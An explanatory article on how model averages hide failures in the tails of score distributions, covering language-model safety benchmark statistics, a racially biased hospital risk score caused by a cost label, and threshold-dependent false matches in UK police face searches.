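# Failures in the tails of a model's score distribution

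## What a score distribution is and how an average hides its tails

Many machine learning models give each case a number, called a score. A medical model scores a patient's risk of falling ill, and a face recognition system scores how alike two photographs are. A score distribution shows how often each score occurs across many cases. It is often crowded in the middle and thin at the ends, which are called its tails.

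Developers tend to report a model's average performance over every case in a test. The people who use the model often care about only one tail of its scores, because they act on the cases there. For example, they treat the riskiest patients, or stop the person whose face matches best. A model can therefore have a good average and still do badly on the cases that people act on.

### From a score to a decision

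A threshold is the score at or above which a system acts on a case. Some organisations set it directly as a score, and others set it as a percentile, which is a position in the ranking of all scores. A tax office with enough staff to audit 3% of returns would set its threshold at the 97th percentile, because 3% of cases lie above it, and accept whatever score that turned out to be. When the population changes, a fixed score may flag more or fewer cases, while a fixed percentile keeps the workload steady but may change the score a case needs to be flagged.

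*Beyond Average Safety* (2026), a paper on training language models further without making them more harmful, has examples of all this in one test. The researchers had each model respond to 700 harmful prompts. A separate classifier then gave each response a probability for each of several kinds of harm, and the researchers used the highest as the score. Their headline number is the share of prompts that score above 0.4, but they also report the score at seven percentiles, from the 10th to the 99th. If an update moved fifty responses from 0.5 to 0.95, the headline number would stay the same because all fifty were already above 0.4, but the upper percentiles would probably rise sharply.

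Some scores are meant to be probabilities, and these are well calibrated if they match how often the outcome occurs. For example, a weather model is well calibrated if it rains on about 70 of every 100 days to which it gives a 70% chance of rain. A model can rank days well without being calibrated. If all of a well-calibrated model's probabilities were halved, the ranking would stay the same and a percentile threshold would pick the same days, but the probabilities would be too low. A similarity score for two faces is usually not a probability, so a score of 0.9 usually doesn't mean there is a 90% chance that the photographs show the same person.

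### Scores, prompts and severity

At least three distributions have tails that matter here, and a finding about one of them does not carry over to the others.

The distribution described so far consists of the model's own scores. Its upper tail holds the cases the model ranks first or assigns the highest confidence. Anyone running the model can identify these cases before checking any answers, because each output comes with a score.

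A model's probability of failure also has a distribution, because it varies across prompts, the requests that users type in. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a harmless response once and a harmful one the next time. Each prompt therefore has an elicitation probability, which is the chance that one sampled response to it shows the behaviour in question. Averaging over prompts hides most of this variation. An average of 1 in 1,000 could come from a model that fails on every prompt once in a thousand responses, or from one that always fails on one prompt in a thousand and never fails on the rest. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) stress in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that rare failures matter because people query these models billions of times a day. At a failure rate of one in a million, a billion queries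 would produce a thousand failures.

It is easy to confuse the failure rate per prompt with the failure rate per response. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives an example from the model card (a developer's summary of its own tests) for Claude 2, an early Anthropic language model. The card reported harmful output on 4 of 328 prompts. The testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but they counted prompts, not responses. Users receive individual responses, and nobody can calculate the rate per response from the prompt count. On one of the four prompts, about half of the sampled responses were harmful.

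Errors vary in severity, meaning how much harm they do. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the distribution of severity with 202 awards of damages in US copyright cases. The mean award on a logarithmic scale was about $31,600, and two standard deviations to either side reached from about $345 to $2.9 million. If the awards follow a bell curve on that scale, their ordinary mean is around $400,000, nearly thirteen times the typical award of $31,600, because a few enormous awards pull it up. Yu and colleagues used the typical figure in their estimate of what copyright failures might cost a chatbot platform each year. They chose it deliberately, to show ordinary conditions, but it leaves out the tail, where most of the expected damages would be.

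(The "long tail" of knowledge, which Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, survey, is something else again: facts that turn up rarely in training text.)

### An update that improves the average

Suppose a company uses a model to draft replies to 10,000 customer letters and sorts the drafts by the model's confidence into ten bins of 1,000. It sends the top bin without checking, and staff read the drafts in the other nine before sending them. The threshold for automatic sending is the 90th percentile of confidence.

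In each of the nine lower bins, 2% of the drafts are wrong, for a total of 180 errors. In the top bin, 20% are wrong, or 200 errors. The overall error rate is 380 in 10,000, or 3.8%. After the company installs an update, the error rate falls to 1% in the lower bins (90 errors) but rises to 25% in the top bin (250 errors), which brings the overall rate down to 3.4%. The company could truthfully announce that errors had fallen by a tenth, even though the number of wrong replies sent unread had risen from 200 to 250.

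Averages can also hide the problem in the model's confidence. Suppose that before the update the mean confidence was 96% in each of the nine lower bins and 98% in the top one. The mean over all the drafts is then 96.2%, exactly the share that the model got right. But the model was right 98% of the time in the lower bins and only 80% in the top bin, so nine 2-point gaps in one direction cancel an 18-point gap in the other. Expected calibration error, a common summary that averages the gaps without regard to direction, would be 3.6 points, still far below the 18-point gap in the top bin.

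In this example, errors are more frequent in the top bin because of something about the model or about the drafts it is surest of. The same complaints could arise even if every bin had the same error rate, 3.8%. The top bin would then hold 38 wrong replies, all of which would go out unread, while staff would have a chance to catch the other 342. Apart from the errors staff miss, every error a customer sees would come from the tail, even though the model is no worse there than anywhere else.

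If errors are concentrated at the extreme, a stricter threshold may raise the error rate among the replies that go out, and the company has to repair the model or its scores. If errors are spread evenly, a stricter threshold reduces unread errors in proportion to unread replies, so the error rate stays at 3.8%. The company then has to decide how much harm each error does and whether a person should check the replies first. Distinguishing the two situations requires comparing the error rate in the tail with the rate outside it. Even a long list of bad cases from the tail is not enough, because both situations produce one.

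### Measures that look at the worst part

The tail average is the mean loss over the worst X% of cases, for a stated X, where a loss is any number that grows as the outcome gets worse. It comes from finance. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, start from a percentile of the losses. At the 90% level, this is the lowest amount that the loss has a 90% probability of not exceeding. Conditional value at risk, the statistical name for the tail average, is the expected loss beyond that amount. Evaluations of language models now use it too. *SHARP* (2026), a method for measuring social harm in model output, compares models mainly by their mean risk over the worst 5% of prompts. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) uses the worst 20% of runs by default, so readers need to know what share of cases each tail average covers before comparing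 two of them.

For the letters, whether the tail average shows the deterioration depends on the unit. If each bin is a unit and its error rate is the loss, the worst tenth of the bins is the top bin alone, and the tail average rises from 20% to 25%, which shows the deterioration. If each letter is a unit, with a loss of 1 for a wrong reply and 0 for a right one, the worst 1,000 letters are the 380 with wrong replies and 620 with right ones, so the tail average is 38%. After the update it is 34%, an apparent improvement.

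The second calculation is correct. *Boosted CVaR Classification* (2021) proves that when a model gives one fixed answer per case and losses are 0 or 1, the tail average equals the error rate divided by the tail share, capped at 100%, so it adds nothing to the ordinary average. The calculation selects cases by their loss rather than by their score, as the company does, and a loss of 0 or 1 doesn't show where in the ranking an error occurred. A tail average becomes informative when losses vary in size, as with a bin's error rate, an elicitation probability or a sum of money.

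The worst-k mean is the mean of the k largest losses, so it applies the same idea to a count instead of a share. *Learning with Average Top-k Loss* (Fan, Lyu and colleagues, 2017) proposed training models on it, as a middle way between the largest single loss (k = 1) and the ordinary average (k = all cases). Over the ten bins, the update raises the worst-2 mean from 11% to 13% and leaves the worst-6 mean at 5%. At k = 7 the mean falls, so the update looks like an improvement.

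| Measure | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Overall error rate | 3.8% | 3.4% |
| Error rate among replies sent unread (top bin) | 20% | 25% |
| Tail average, worst tenth of bins | 20% | 25% |
| Tail average, worst tenth of letters, right or wrong | 38% | 34% |
| Worst-2 mean over bins | 11% | 13% |
| Worst-7 mean over bins | 4.6% | 4.4% |

When cases are divided into groups, the worst-group rate is the highest error rate of any group. *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (2025) reports results for ten domains of safety. The average score over all models and domains was 73.2%, and the six best models each averaged above 83%, but none of those six responded safely to a majority of the tests on privacy and impersonation. The worst-group rate is easy to explain, but it reveals only weaknesses that are concentrated in particular groups. If the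 company in the example grouped its letters by region, and each region had the same mix of bins as the whole, the error rate in every region would fall from 3.8% to 3.4%, so the worst-group rate would fall along with the average.

### Why tails are hard to measure

All of these measures need data from the tail, where there is little of it. The problem is clearest when testing finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n tests is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives a p of very nearly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the true rate were any higher, the chance of seeing no failures would be less than 5%, so 3/n serves as a 95% upper bound on the failure rate. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this formula, for n above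 30, to surgeons reporting operations without a single death or complication.

Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 tests with no failures. AdvBench, a widely cited set of harmful requests, has only 520 requests. Kaur calculates that a run on it with no failures puts an upper bound of 0.57%, or about 1 in 174, on the failure rate, and that a model that fails once in 1,000 times would still have a 59% chance of passing all 520. The number of tests needed rises in proportion to the rarity of the failure. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) estimates that ruling out a failure rate of one in a billion takes roughly three billion runs with no failures.

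The strength of the evidence about a tail depends on the number of tests inside it. To show that fewer than 1 in 1,000 of its unread replies are wrong, the company with the letters would need to check 3,000 replies from the top bin and find no errors, which means about 30,000 letters if it drew them at random. Because it can see the scores, it can avoid most of that work by checking only the highest-scoring drafts. This doesn't work for elicitation probabilities, because nobody knows which prompts are the bad ones before trying them. Automated red teaming, in which software searches for prompts that make a model misbehave, does find severe failures. But it does so by shifting the mix towards prompts that cause failures, as *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) points out, so the results don't give the probability of failure under an ordinary mix. Extreme value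 theory, which extrapolates from the worst results seen to worse ones not yet seen, is one way to learn more from limited data.

The 3/n rule also gives too low a bound for real test sets. Test writers often produce many prompts from one template, and ten variations on a request provide less information than ten separate requests. With families of 25 prompts and a correlation of 0.1 within each family, Kaur's correction reduces 520 prompts to the equivalent of about 150, which raises the bound to roughly 2%. Kaur calls this kind of substitution a first approximation. The test prompts must also resemble those in real use. Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar set, HarmBench, with 9,089 queries from real users, and found the benchmark prompts more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. Those queries came from ordinary users, though, and determined attackers' prompts may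 be more similar to the benchmarks.

Treating an upper bound as an estimate can also lead to a bad choice. A new model that passes 30 tests without a failure has a 95% upper bound of 10%, and a buyer who took this for its failure rate would prefer an old model known to fail 5% of the time. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns against using the 95% bound as a cautious figure in later decisions. It recommends stating what one already knew about the risk and carrying the whole range of uncertainty forward.

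The rule also assumes that testers know which failure they are looking for. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) addresses the combined probability of all the kinds of failure that testing has not yet found, and its calculation uses the number of kinds seen exactly once.

### What averages are good for

An average is steadier than a tail measure because it uses every case in the test. With 10,000 letters, the overall error rate of 3.8% has a margin of error of about 0.4 points either way, while the top bin's 20% rests on 1,000 letters and has a margin of about 2.5 points. A smaller margin doesn't guarantee that the average will reveal a change, though. On two separate samples of this size, chance alone could easily explain the fall in the overall rate from 3.8% to 3.4%, but is unlikely to explain the top bin's rise from 20% to 25%.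 An average also requires fewer choices. A tail measure needs a share, a k or a set of groups, and changing k from 5 to 7 was enough to make the update look like an improvement instead of a step back. A developer who chose the tail measure after seeing the results could often find a flattering one, which is hard to do with a fixed test and a plain average.

This is easier if the developer can choose the test. *Position* (2026), a paper about state-of-the-art claims, cites evidence that the choice of datasets alone can make a large fraction of methods look best in class. It argues that mean scores help an engineer with a deadline find a good model but don't prove that one model is superior to another. In its example, a model used as a chemistry tutor may have a strong average over many subjects but be weak in chemistry.

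How well an average represents its parts varies from test to test. In *The Flaw of Averages*, Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025) examined 19 multiple-choice benchmarks with 36 models. They sorted each benchmark's questions into clusters, measured how evenly performance was spread across them, and removed questions that were too alike. After this removal, accuracy stayed fairly stable on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, but shifted substantially on PubMedQA, which covers medical research. So some averages summarise their contents fairly, at least across subjects.

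Rewording is a harsher test of stability. In *The Wording Effect* (2026), one model's reported score of 93.4% fell to 38.2% when a problem counted as solved only if the model got it right under every phrasing. Part of the drop comes from the scoring rule, because each added phrasing gives the model another chance to fail. The result shows that the model's success on a given problem is fragile, but its average score across phrasings could still be far above 38%.

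A single number for a safety benchmark treats all failures as alike. Of the 210 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 79% relied mainly or wholly on pass-or-fail rates. Only 36 distinguished degrees of severity, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for their scale. The rates also don't account for how often each kind of request occurs. Claude 3 Opus, an older Anthropic model, refused 69% of the benchmark's requests for sexual content and 83% of those concerning violence or extremism. Yu and colleagues then weighted the failures by how common such requests were in a collection of real chats, and estimated exposure at 1.9% of queries in the case of sexual content and 0.14% in the case of violence. They caution that the chats are a biased sample, but a gap that large would remain even if the bias were considerable.

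Kaur defends the benchmarks within limits. If harm occurs about once in 100 responses, 299 independent prompts keep the chance of missing it entirely below 5%, and seven of the eight test suites in Kaur's audit are that large. If it occurs once in 1,000, none of the suites is large enough, since the largest has 2,100 prompts. Comparing two models takes more data. If one model fails 1% of the time and the other half as often, a tester needs about 3,700 prompts for each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, the chance is 23%. Kaur had to assume the underlying harm rates because developers publish few, but the calculations work for any rate. A single score from a benchmark of ordinary size can support a claim that common failures have become uncommon, but not a claim about failures at 1 in 10,000, because a model that fails at that rate would still get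 a clean result on AdvBench about 95% of the time.

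## A hospital risk score that under-ranked Black patients at the enrolment cut-off

Many American health systems run care programmes that give patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra doctor's appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use risk scores to decide who should get them. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) showed that one widely used score ranked Black patients below equally sick White patients. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply scores of this type to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

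The researchers studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White insured patients of a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. Each patient received a score once a year, based on the previous year's insurance claims. Patients above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for the programme. For those above the 55th, the health system sent background information to the patient's own doctor and asked whether the patient would benefit.

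### Same score, different health

A simple comparison of scores would not have suggested that Black patients were under-ranked, because the average Black patient was at the 52nd percentile and the average White patient at the 50th. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample and 17.7% of those above the automatic threshold, so an auditor who compared only selection rates might have concluded that the score favoured Black patients.

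Obermeyer and colleagues instead compared Black and White patients who had the same score. At each percentile of the score, they used medical records to measure how ill patients were in the year the score was supposed to predict, then compared the averages for the two groups. An unbiased score should satisfy E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White] at every value of R, where R is the score, Y is the outcome and E is the mean. They then ran the same comparison with medical costs as Y instead of health.

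The score understated how sick Black patients were relative to White patients. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, while White patients had 3.8. Laboratory results and vital signs also showed more severe illness among Black patients than among White patients with the same score. For example, their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher, and their glycated haemoglobin, a measure of long-term blood sugar, was 0.6 percentage points higher. Using earlier medical studies, the researchers calculated that gaps of this size imply differences in mortality of 7.6% and 30% respectively. These two figures are extrapolations because the study did not count deaths.

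### A good prediction of the wrong outcome

An analyst who checked the score against spending would have found it about equally accurate for Black and White patients, even in the upper tail. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

The developers had trained the model to predict patients' costs. The outcome that a model learns to predict is its label, and cost was a proxy label, a measurable stand-in for the medical need that the health system cared about. Cost was a reasonable choice because sicker people usually cost more, the programme was partly meant to save money, and the Society of Actuaries had used cost to judge the accuracy of ten leading algorithms.

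Spending depends on how much care people receive as well as how much they need. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. When the researchers compared patients with the same specific conditions, the gap was still $1,144. Black patients had lower costs for surgery and specialists, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the study had insurance, so a lack of it can't explain these differences. The researchers suggest several other causes, including poor transport, distrust of the health system and doctors' attitudes, but their data cannot separate them.

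The model under-ranked Black patients even though it did not use race as an input. If equally sick Black patients cost less, an accurate forecast of cost will rank them lower, with or without data on race.

### Who would get the places

Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer ranking to measure the effect on enrolment. They replaced healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. At the 97th percentile, this raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. The data contained about 100,000 yearly scores, so about 3,000 were above this threshold, and roughly 860 of those places would have gone to Black patients instead of White patients.

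The 46.5% measures the size of the disparity, and a real model would be unlikely to reach it. The simulation used patients' actual health, which is not available when a model makes its predictions, and it swapped patients in only one direction, so sicker White patients below the threshold stayed there.

A second experiment gives a better idea of what is achievable. The researchers trained three models in the same way, again without race as an input, and changed only the label. One predicted total costs, another avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third the number of active chronic conditions. The table shows the share of each outcome accounted for by the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

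| Label | Total costs | Avoidable costs | Chronic conditions | Black share of the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each of the three models predicted its own label best but predicted the others reasonably well. The choice of label had far more effect on which patients scored highest. Training on chronic conditions instead of total costs nearly doubled the Black share of that group. A developer who compared the models only on how accurately they predicted costs would have chosen the one that selected the fewest Black patients.

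Doctors did little to correct the ranking. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. The share would have been 18.3% if patients had been drawn at random from the same score levels, and chance could easily explain the difference. If doctors had picked the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level, the share would have been 26.9%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and confirmed the result. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. When the manufacturer and the researchers tried a label that combined health with cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. They tested this label on existing data, and in 2019 they still hoped to include the improvement in a later version of the product.

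### A failure along the whole score

The score was also wrong well below the 97th percentile. Black patients had worse laboratory results and vital signs than White patients at every level of the score, and the simulation raised their share at every threshold above the 50th percentile. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions than White patients. Across the whole sample they had 58% more (1.90 against 1.20), even though the two groups had nearly equal average percentiles. The whole-sample comparison is only a rough guide because it doesn't hold the score fixed, but there is no sign in it that the failure was concentrated in the tail.

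The consequences of under-ranking were concentrated near the cut-off for automatic enrolment. A small upward correction could have given a Black patient at the 96th percentile a place in the programme, but it would have changed nothing for a Black patient at the 30th percentile, whose score may also have been too low.

Moving the threshold would not have solved the problem. A lower one would have admitted more patients from both groups, but in the same order, so Black patients would still have needed to be sicker to qualify. The researchers found the failure because they could compare the score with an outcome other than cost. A closer look at costs in the tail would not have revealed it, because the two groups' costs matched there too.

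### Calibration within groups

The researchers' test is a form of calibration within groups. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) defines this for probability scores, which must be well calibrated in each group separately. The hospital used its score as a ranking, so Obermeyer and colleagues tested a looser version, in which patients with the same score should have the same average outcomes in each group.

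*On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) points out that calibration within groups does not depend on any decision later made using the score. This makes it useful when there is no fixed rule to audit, as with the patients between the 55th and 97th percentiles, whose doctors decided case by case.

Calibration is always to a particular outcome, however, and the hospital's score was roughly calibrated to cost within each group. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) describes the same problem with diabetes. A model can be well calibrated to doctors' diagnoses and still underestimate how many people have the disease, because some people are never diagnosed. In the paper's example, the score was too low for every racial group, but the error was largest for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients.

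A score that is calibrated within groups can also be unfair to people inside a group. Suppose 20% of the people in a poor district would repay a loan, and a bank gives everyone there a score of 20%. The scores are perfectly calibrated for the district, but the bank has not tried to find the people who would repay. In *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) proposed a stronger condition, multicalibration, to prevent this.

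Multicalibration requires a score to be calibrated within every group in a large collection of possibly overlapping groups. A hospital's collection could include women, people over 60, people with kidney disease, and every combination of these. For each group S and each score v, the average true risk of the members of S with that score should be within a small tolerance, α, of v. If a simple pattern in the bank's records identifies the reliable borrowers, and the collection includes that group, the bank can no longer give them all 20%.

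An iterative algorithm achieves this by finding a group and a score level where predictions are too high or too low on average, shifting those predictions, and repeating until no gap larger than the tolerance remains. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that it can start from any existing model and end with one that is at least as accurate, as measured by squared distance from the true risks. The amount of data needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but small groups require much more data. In the simplest version of the analysis, halving the size of the smallest group multiplies the bound on the data needed by 64, although the paper later improves that bound.

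The formal definition exempts a small fraction of each group, to allow for score levels with too few people to check. Few members of a group may have extreme scores, so a risk score could satisfy the definition and still be wrong about the people with the highest scores.

Some companies already use multicalibration at scale. *MCGrad* (2025) describes a version that significantly outperformed a standard recalibration method on 24 of 27 models in live tests. It also reduced expected calibration error on 86% of more than 120 models. These are mostly overall measures, so they show that multicalibration is practical and can improve a model's predictions, but give less evidence of how particular groups fared.

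Multicalibration alone would not have fixed the hospital's score. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues designed it for bias that arises when a model learns from data, and explicitly set aside bias already in the data. If the label is cost, multicalibration makes the predictions of cost more accurate for more groups, but patients who cost less still rank below equally sick patients who cost more.

### Why equal error rates usually conflict with calibration

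Another common idea of fairness is that a model's error rates should be the same for each group. People who will fall ill should be equally likely to be missed, and people who will stay healthy should be equally likely to get a false alarm. This usually conflicts with calibration when the groups have different base rates, meaning the outcome is more common in one than in the other.

Suppose a model gives everyone in two groups of 1,000 people a risk of either 60% or 10%. Both scores are exactly right in both groups, and a clinic flags everyone who scores 60%.

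| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with a score of 60% | 500 | 100 |
| People with a score of 10% | 500 | 900 |
| People who fall ill | 350 | 150 |
| Share of flagged people who fall ill | 60% | 60% |
| Share of healthy people flagged | 31% | 5% |
| Share of ill people missed | 14% | 60% |

Flagged people are equally likely to be ill in both groups, but healthy people in group A are about six times as likely to be flagged as healthy people in group B, and ill people in group B are about four times as likely to be missed as ill people in group A. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) proves that whenever base rates differ between two groups and flagged people have the outcome equally often in both, the false-positive rate, the false-negative rate or both must differ.

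Kleinberg and colleagues proved a version that doesn't need a threshold. They compare average scores instead of error rates. People who have the outcome should get the same average score, a, in both groups, and people who don't should also get the same average score, b, in both groups. In a calibrated group the average score equals the base rate, p, so pa + (1 − p)b = p, which rearranges to b = (1 − a) × p/(1 − p). If two groups have different values of p but share the same a and b, then a must be 1 and b must be 0, which is perfect prediction. The conditions still conflict if they only have to hold approximately.

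The theorem came out of a dispute about COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists found that, among defendants who were not rearrested, the tool had labelled Black defendants high risk more often than White defendants. Defenders replied that the scores were equally well calibrated for both groups. Both findings were correct, but an imperfect tool could not have satisfied both sides, because rearrest rates differed between the groups.

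Kleinberg and colleagues do not recommend one criterion over the other. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues lean towards calibration and illustrate why with a weather example. A forecaster gives city A an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days and city B a 20% chance, and it rains on eight days in A and two in B. The forecasts were excellent, yet the forecast chance of rain on sunny days was 80% in A and 20% in B. The mayor of A could complain that the forecasts scared off tourists, but nobody could have known in advance which days would be sunny. The argument is weaker if forecasters could have told the days apart with better data. It also gives little comfort to a defendant who stays in jail because of a high score but would not have reoffended.

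This trade-off does not excuse the hospital's score, which was miscalibrated on health and came much closer to calibration when the label was changed. A repaired score would probably still have had unequal error rates, because the Black patients in the study were sicker on average. Police face searches raise a separate complication, because their differences in error rates change with the threshold.

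### Labels and inputs since 2019

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) later showed, in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, that when developers have only a proxy label, giving the model more information can make it worse. Suppose two people have the same arrest record, but one lives in a heavily policed area. That person is more likely to be arrested again, but their record probably reflects fewer offences, because heavy policing turns more offences into arrests. If the area itself has little effect on behaviour, adding it to the model improves predictions of arrest but worsens predictions of crime.

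They then tested the idea on a synthetic version of the hospital data, which Obermeyer and colleagues had released to protect patients' privacy. Both models predicted future cost, but one used all the available data and the other left out past spending and demographic details such as race, age and sex. At every programme size, the model with less data selected more Black patients and more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases. The test doesn't show how much of the gain came from dropping past spending and how much from dropping demographics.

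Leaving out race can also do harm. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* examines a score that relied partly on family medical history, which health records capture less completely for Black patients. Without race as an input, the score underestimated their risk. Adding it raised the Black share of the top half of scores from 66.1% to 74.4%, with similar results in the top 25%, 10% and 1%. This is compatible with the hospital finding, because adding race can help a model correct for a faulty input, but if the label is faulty, as it was in the hospital, it may only help the model predict that Black patients will receive less care.

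Developers still build models that predict cost, though some now check them by race. *Prediction of non emergent acute care utilization and cost among patients* covers people on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. It compared predicted with observed costs for each racial group, a check that the hospital's score would have passed.

### Regulation up to 2026

American regulators began to address such tools after the study, but have since withdrawn some of the requirements. In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services issued a rule against discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. McDermott Will & Schulte's *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools* (2025) explains that the rule covers discrimination through tools that support decisions about patients, and that this part took effect on 1 May 2025. Providers must make reasonable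 efforts to identify where they use such tools. Shortly before the deadline, the American College of Radiology warned that a departmental reorganisation and the removal of online guidance had made future enforcement uncertain. A federal court later struck down parts of the rule concerning the definition of sex discrimination, but Hylant's *Key Section 1557 Nondiscrimination Provisions Permanently Vacated Following Court Rulings* (2026) reports that the other requirements still stand.

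From January 2025, a separate rule required developers of federally certified health record software to give users 31 facts about any predictive tool in the software, including its intended use, the data it had learned from and how well it performed. Developers also had to manage the tool's risks. On 26 October 2026, ONC, the federal office that certifies the software, finalised a rule that ends both duties from 28 December. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* had proposed removing 34 of the 60 certification criteria. *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the final version removes only 14 but still ends the disclosure requirement for predictive tools.

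ONC argued that clinicians rarely read the disclosures and that compliance discouraged investment. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) agrees that few clinicians read them but argues that their main readers were the hospital staff who buy and oversee the tools. Many of these tools fall outside the Food and Drug Administration's review of medical devices, so the nondiscrimination rule is their only federal safeguard. Hospitals can still demand the same information in their contracts. To catch a failure like the one in 2019, they would need to ask which outcome the developer trained the model to predict and compare the scores with their own health records for each group of patients.

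## UK police face searches: false matches that depend on the threshold

When British police have a picture of a suspect but no name, they can search for the face among about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. They run around 25,000 of these searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The *Summary* accompanied an independent test in which the software almost always ranked the right person first when that person was in the test database. At some thresholds, though, the software also produced false matches far more often for Black and Asian people than for White people.

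### How a face search works

Police submit a picture, called the probe, to search a collection of images, called the gallery. The software scores each gallery image for its similarity to the probe and returns a candidate list of the highest-scoring images. Police can cap the length of the list, and they can also set a threshold, which is a minimum score for inclusion. A search with a threshold may return no candidates. If it does return some, officers compare the faces by eye.

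These searches use retrospective facial recognition, which works on existing images. Live facial recognition is a separate practice that scans people as they pass a camera. As of March 2026, 13 of the 43 police forces in England and Wales used live facial recognition, according to POST, Parliament's science and technology office.

Testers measure two rates. The true positive identification rate, or hit rate, is the share of searches for people in the gallery that return the right person. The false positive identification rate is the share of searches for people not in the gallery that return anyone. With no threshold, the false positive rate is 100%, because the software always returns the most similar faces it has.

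### Why a larger gallery produces more false matches

When the person in the probe image is not in the gallery, a false match occurs if the highest score reaches the threshold. The false positive rate therefore depends on the upper tail of the scores between different people, and a larger gallery gives more chances of an extreme score. If each comparison independently has a chance f of reaching the threshold, the chance of at least one false match in a gallery of N images is 1 − (1 − f)^N, which is close to N × f when N × f is small.

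NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), from the American standards institute that tests face recognition software, gives an example with a gallery of 20,000 women and 80,000 men. Two different women have a 1 in 100,000 chance of a false match, two different men have a 1 in 10 million chance, and the software never matches a woman with a man. Multiplying each chance by the number of women or men in the gallery gives a false positive rate of about 20% for women and 0.8% for men. A search for a woman is therefore about 25 times as likely to return a false match, even though women make up only a fifth of the gallery.

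The formula doesn't fit all software. Some programs adjust each score for the rest of the gallery, and others don't compare the probe with every image. NIST notes that false positive rates for some of these programs may stay stable as the gallery grows.

### The test of the police software

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (December 2025) describes a test of the Cognitec algorithm used in the Police National Database. The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers, who were actors and extras from agencies or police cadets under 18, to search a gallery of about 180,000 custody images. The gallery had roughly equal numbers of Asian, Black and White women and men. In 3,513 searches the gallery included another photograph of the volunteer, and in 3,914 it did not.

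With no threshold, the top match was correct in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. The right person came second in two of the others, and the software could not process the remaining photograph. This 99.9% hit rate was almost identical for every group, but it doesn't cover searches for people who are not in the gallery. Differences between groups appeared when the laboratory applied a threshold.

| Threshold | False positives: White | Asian | Black | Hits: White | Asian | Black |
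|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 99.7% | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| 0.75 | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 99.1% | 100.0% | 99.5% |
| 0.80 | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 98.7% | 99.4% | 99.2% |
| 0.85 | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 96.9% | 99.2% | 96.8% |
| 0.90 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 91.3% | 97.9% | 86.9% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. It was 5.2% for people aged 21 to 29 and 0.1% for those over 41. Raising the threshold to 0.90 eliminated the observed false positives but created a disparity in missed matches. The software missed about 13% of Black subjects who were in the gallery, 9% of White subjects and 2% of Asian subjects.

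These disparities harm different people. A false match can draw an innocent person in the gallery into an investigation, and that person usually belongs to the same group as the person in the probe image. A missed match may let a suspect escape attention, which harms victims and investigators.

Separate thresholds would help some groups more than others. Asian subjects had high scores for both true and false matches, so a threshold of 0.85 for them would have given results fairly close to those for White subjects at 0.80. Black subjects at 0.85 still had more false matches and fewer hits than White subjects at 0.80, so the software was worse at telling Black subjects apart. However, NIST points out that a system usually can't change its threshold according to who is in the photograph.

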